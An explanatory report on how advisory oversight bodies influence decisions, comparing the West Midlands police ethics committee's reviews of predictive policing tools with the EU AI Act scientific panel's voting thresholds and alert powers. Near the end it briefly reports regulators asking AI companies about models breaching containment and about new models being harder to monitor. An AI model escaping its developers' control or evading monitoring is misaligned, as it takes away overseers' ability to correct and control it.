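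The members are volunteers with experience in fields such as law, data science and ethics, along with representatives of the police and the commissioner. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee minutes and advice 10.05.23* (2023) list at least nine members, including two who sent apologies. The commissioner's office appointed the chair, Marion Oswald of Northumbria University, who held the post from the start. In *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022), Oswald writes that her role includes helping to set the agenda and recruit new members.

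The people who receive the advice therefore have colleagues present when the committee forms it. In June 2024 Jonathan Jardine, the commissioner's chief executive, became the office's senior representative on the committee, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). Their presence could make members more deferential, but the committee also needs the police to explain how they would use a tool. The commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024) show the chair asking whether a senior officer would attend future meetings, which suggests that attendance had lapsed.

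The committee meets every three months. The Lab and the officer responsible for a project present it, and a free-form discussion follows. The committee then makes one of six recommendations (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*). It can advise the force to approve the project, approve it with minor amendments, approve it with major amendments or reject it. It can also ask for more information or, if the force has already acted on the Lab's research, advise it to continue or change course. Asking for more information is useful to a divided committee, because members who disagree about a tool can often agree that they don't know enough about it.

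By July 2024 the committee had met twenty times, and the commissioner's office had published the minutes of all but the latest meeting. This is far more than OpenAI or Anthropic has published about its overseers. But the minutes are summaries and don't always name the person who objected. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Data Ethics Committee minutes and advice 08.02.23* (2023) reports only that a "Member expressed concern" about data on individual staff. An outsider can learn what worried the committee but can't tell whether the same person raised every objection.

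### How often the committee refused

A base rate for this committee's decisions requires a count of its approvals, conditions and refusals, but the published evaluations support only a partial count. Oswald counted eighteen projects between April 2019 and September 2020: thirteen from the Lab, four from a national police analytics programme and one from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The committee commended the aims of most of them, but this did not amount to approving the tools.

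At least two of the eighteen projects ended. The committee advised against a tool for predicting serious violence, and the Lab abandoned a tool for predicting community tension because it could not link reports of tension to later violence. That is 11 per cent, but a forecaster can't use it as the committee's refusal rate because it is a minimum and includes projects that ended for any reason. A committee member later told Oswald and colleagues that numerous projects had stopped.

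Their evaluation drew on 26 interviews: ten with committee members, six with police and Lab staff, and ten with community representatives. They found no public document that systematically recorded whether the force had followed the advice on each project. One committee member hoped the work made a real difference but could not see whether it did.

The evaluators were also close to the committee they were evaluating. Oswald led the research while she chaired the committee, and the May 2023 minutes list Claire Paterson-Young, the second author, as a member. Northumbria University explains that other members of the team carried out the interviews and analysis, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The most persuasive evidence in the evaluation comes from police staff, including some who complained about the committee.

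### A tool for predicting serious violence

The violence tool, called Most Serious Violence, came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a programme that the Home Office funded for police forces across the country. It was meant to predict whether a person would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. A police interviewee recalled telling the committee that the tool could do this with 54 per cent accuracy. Members kept replying that this was not good enough. The figure turned out to have been inflated by an error in the code.

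In July 2020 the committee recommended that the project not proceed. According to Oswald, the two main reasons were that the tool's precision was 38 per cent at best and that the safeguards against coercive use of its predictions were too weak. Precision is the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly, so at 38 per cent, 62 of every 100 people flagged as future violent offenders would be flagged wrongly. One police interviewee said that acting on the predictions would have meant officers "knocking on the door".

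Oswald's account of the decision gives the committee's reasons but no vote count. The free-form discussions suggest that members usually look for consensus, although they can also end in a show of hands. It is therefore unclear whether everyone opposed the tool or a few members persuaded the rest.

The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's advice, though the coding error might have ended it anyway. Members had objected to the tool even when the error made it look more accurate than it was.

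The committee seems to have been less alert to a similar weakness in another tool. The Lab's Integrated Offender Management model predicts which known offenders will move on to crimes that cause serious harm. An internal evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 reported these results:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 0.92 |
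| Sensitivity | Share of future high-harm offenders whom the model flagged | 0.75 |
| Specificity | Share of other offenders whom the model correctly left unflagged | 0.93 |
| Precision | Share of flagged offenders who moved on to high-harm crime | 0.38 |

These figures fit a group in which about 54 of every 1,000 offenders moved on to high-harm crime. The model would have flagged 41 of those 54, and 66 of the other 946. Predicting that no offender would move on to high-harm crime would have been right 95 per cent of the time, compared with the model's 92 per cent. A model can therefore be highly accurate and still raise many false alarms, just as someone who always guesses approval can seem skilled at forecasting a board's decisions.

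Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the fall in precision in the minutes from November 2022 onward. Members may have discussed it without the minutes recording it, and early results from a rebuilt model were already much better. Offender managers also made little use of the model's predictions. Still, a committee that works by discussion depends on somebody noticing a problem, so on technical questions the deciding member may be the one who understands the figures.

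### Advice that works like permission

The committee has no formal power to stop anything, but some police staff have treated it as though it did. One complained that the Lab had finished tools that were not in use "because they are waiting for permission", although the decision belonged to the chief constable. If the force waits for a favourable recommendation, the committee's approval is in effect required, and a request for more information delays a tool just as a refusal would.

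Lab staff also anticipate objections. One interviewee, who helped prepare the proposals, described warning colleagues that the Lab would not put certain proposals before the committee in the form they had suggested. The interviewee thus confirmed that staff change or withdraw proposals to avoid a refusal, though not how often. Outsiders can only guess whether managers at OpenAI and Anthropic do the same.

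The committee has changed some tools without stopping them. Because members worried about bias, the Lab removed from the offender model the records of police searches that had found nothing. A police interviewee said this kind of change had not made the model less effective. But one committee member thought the Lab's revisions sometimes missed the point of the advice.

The longest dispute was about people whom the police suspected but had not charged. The committee had advised the Lab to build the offender model only on people facing charges. In November 2022 an internal evaluation recommended adding data on suspects, partly because offender managers already used such data in their work. In June 2024 some members still worried about the presumption of innocence and about a large increase in the number of people flagged as high risk. They asked when the model might flag someone on suspicion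 alone. Persistent objectors had at least kept the question open, although the Lab had returned with a proposal that the committee had earlier advised against.

### Chatbots, stalking and Copilot

The committee is now called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Its annual report for 2024/25 describes revised terms of reference and closer ties to the commissioner's office. The panel reviewed an AI chatbot for non-emergency calls several times before the force began using it. After members raised concerns, the force made the chatbot tell callers they were not talking to a person and gave them a way to reach one.

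The panel also reviewed an algorithm that estimates which people involved in stalking cases might later commit or suffer serious crimes. Members worried about false positives and false negatives, as they had with the violence tool, and asked the developers to return after further work. The report was written for a board that holds the police to account, which was a reason to present the panel's work favourably. But it describes specific changes, which are better evidence of influence than its general statement that officials always consider the advice.

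The report does not mention Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant whose use by the force came to light in January 2026. It covers an earlier period and describes only selected projects, so it is unclear whether the panel ever reviewed Copilot. The panel could have missed Copilot because it can review only what others bring to it. Most of its early work came from the Lab, and staff can start using a ready-made assistant without the Lab building anything.

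### Sixty experts in Brussels

The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to sixty experts, and the Commission has filled every place with people who answered a public call. The experts serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for an AI provider. At least four fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country.

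The regulation sets a different threshold for each thing the panel might want to do:

| Action | Support needed | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing with outside groups | 3 members | The chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise it |
| Ask the Commission to demand information from a company | One third of members, or 20 of 60 | The AI Office, which must give reasons if it refuses |
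| Send a qualified alert about a model | A majority of members, or 31 of 60 | The AI Office, which may close the alert |

A request for information needs 20 votes and an alert needs 31. If each expert independently supports a proposal with probability 0.4, a request gets enough support 88 per cent of the time and an alert only 4 per cent of the time. A given member is pivotal for an alert with probability 0.025, compared with 0.346 in the earlier five-member body. These figures are not forecasts, because experts who see the same evidence will not vote independently, but they show why one appointment matters much less here than on OpenAI's committee.

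An alert needs a majority of all members, so absences count against it. However, the regulation requires the panel to adopt rules on voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, an expert who did not respond would help the alert pass instead of helping to block it. The regulation does not specify whether silence can count towards the 31 votes.

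### What the Commission can do with an alert

The panel can issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The alert must identify a contact at the company and give the facts and reasons behind it.

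The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or request measures from the company. It may also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents. But under Article 90 of the Act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the Commission "may" use its powers and does not have to. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert, and it can pause that period by asking for more information. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons for doing so, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for information.

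The Commission can also use these powers without an alert, so an alert adds most when the AI Office would not otherwise have acted. But the same office can close the alert. Closing one that 31 independent experts had supported might embarrass it, especially if the model later caused harm. Axon paused its drone under that kind of pressure, but nobody has tested whether it would work on the AI Office.

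In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work without mentioning one. The panel could have issued an alert without the public knowing, because the regulation allows its secretariat to withhold opinions that would reveal trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests.

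The panel has influenced enforcement more quietly by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its members did this after a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the European Council to ensure that the AI Act is fully enforced and that the Commission's questions lead to stronger steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

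### Chair, drafter, objector and official

The evidence is strongest for the official who receives the advice. In the West Midlands, the chief constable makes the final decision on operations, even if some staff behave as though the committee does. In Brussels, the AI Office receives the panel's alerts and decides what to do about them. It also runs the panel's secretariat with the Commission's research centre. Its capacity limits what it can do with the advice. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, fewer than the panel has members.

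The EU regulation also gives the drafter, called the rapporteur, considerable formal power. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the chair. Only the rapporteur can submit a request for information, and only those three people can see the company's reply. The other 57 members must largely rely on their account of it. Any member can start work on an alert without being asked, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Whether a rapporteur has ever changed the panel's conclusions is still unknown, since the Commission has not said which members wrote the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

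The two chairs have different sources of influence. Oswald helped choose the topics and new members of a small committee, which could affect its advice more than a casting vote would. The EU panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair, according to the European Commission, which makes the formal appointment. He must be consulted about rapporteurs but cannot select them alone. Neither record shows a chair turning a divided discussion into a particular recommendation.

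The West Midlands dispute over suspects is good evidence that persistent objections can delay a tool. It doesn't show whether one stubborn member was enough to cause the delay, because the published accounts refer only to "some members". The median member is just as hard to identify. To do so, the committee's minutes would have to record which recommendation each member preferred before the discussion began, and the EU panel would have to publish how its members voted on an alert.
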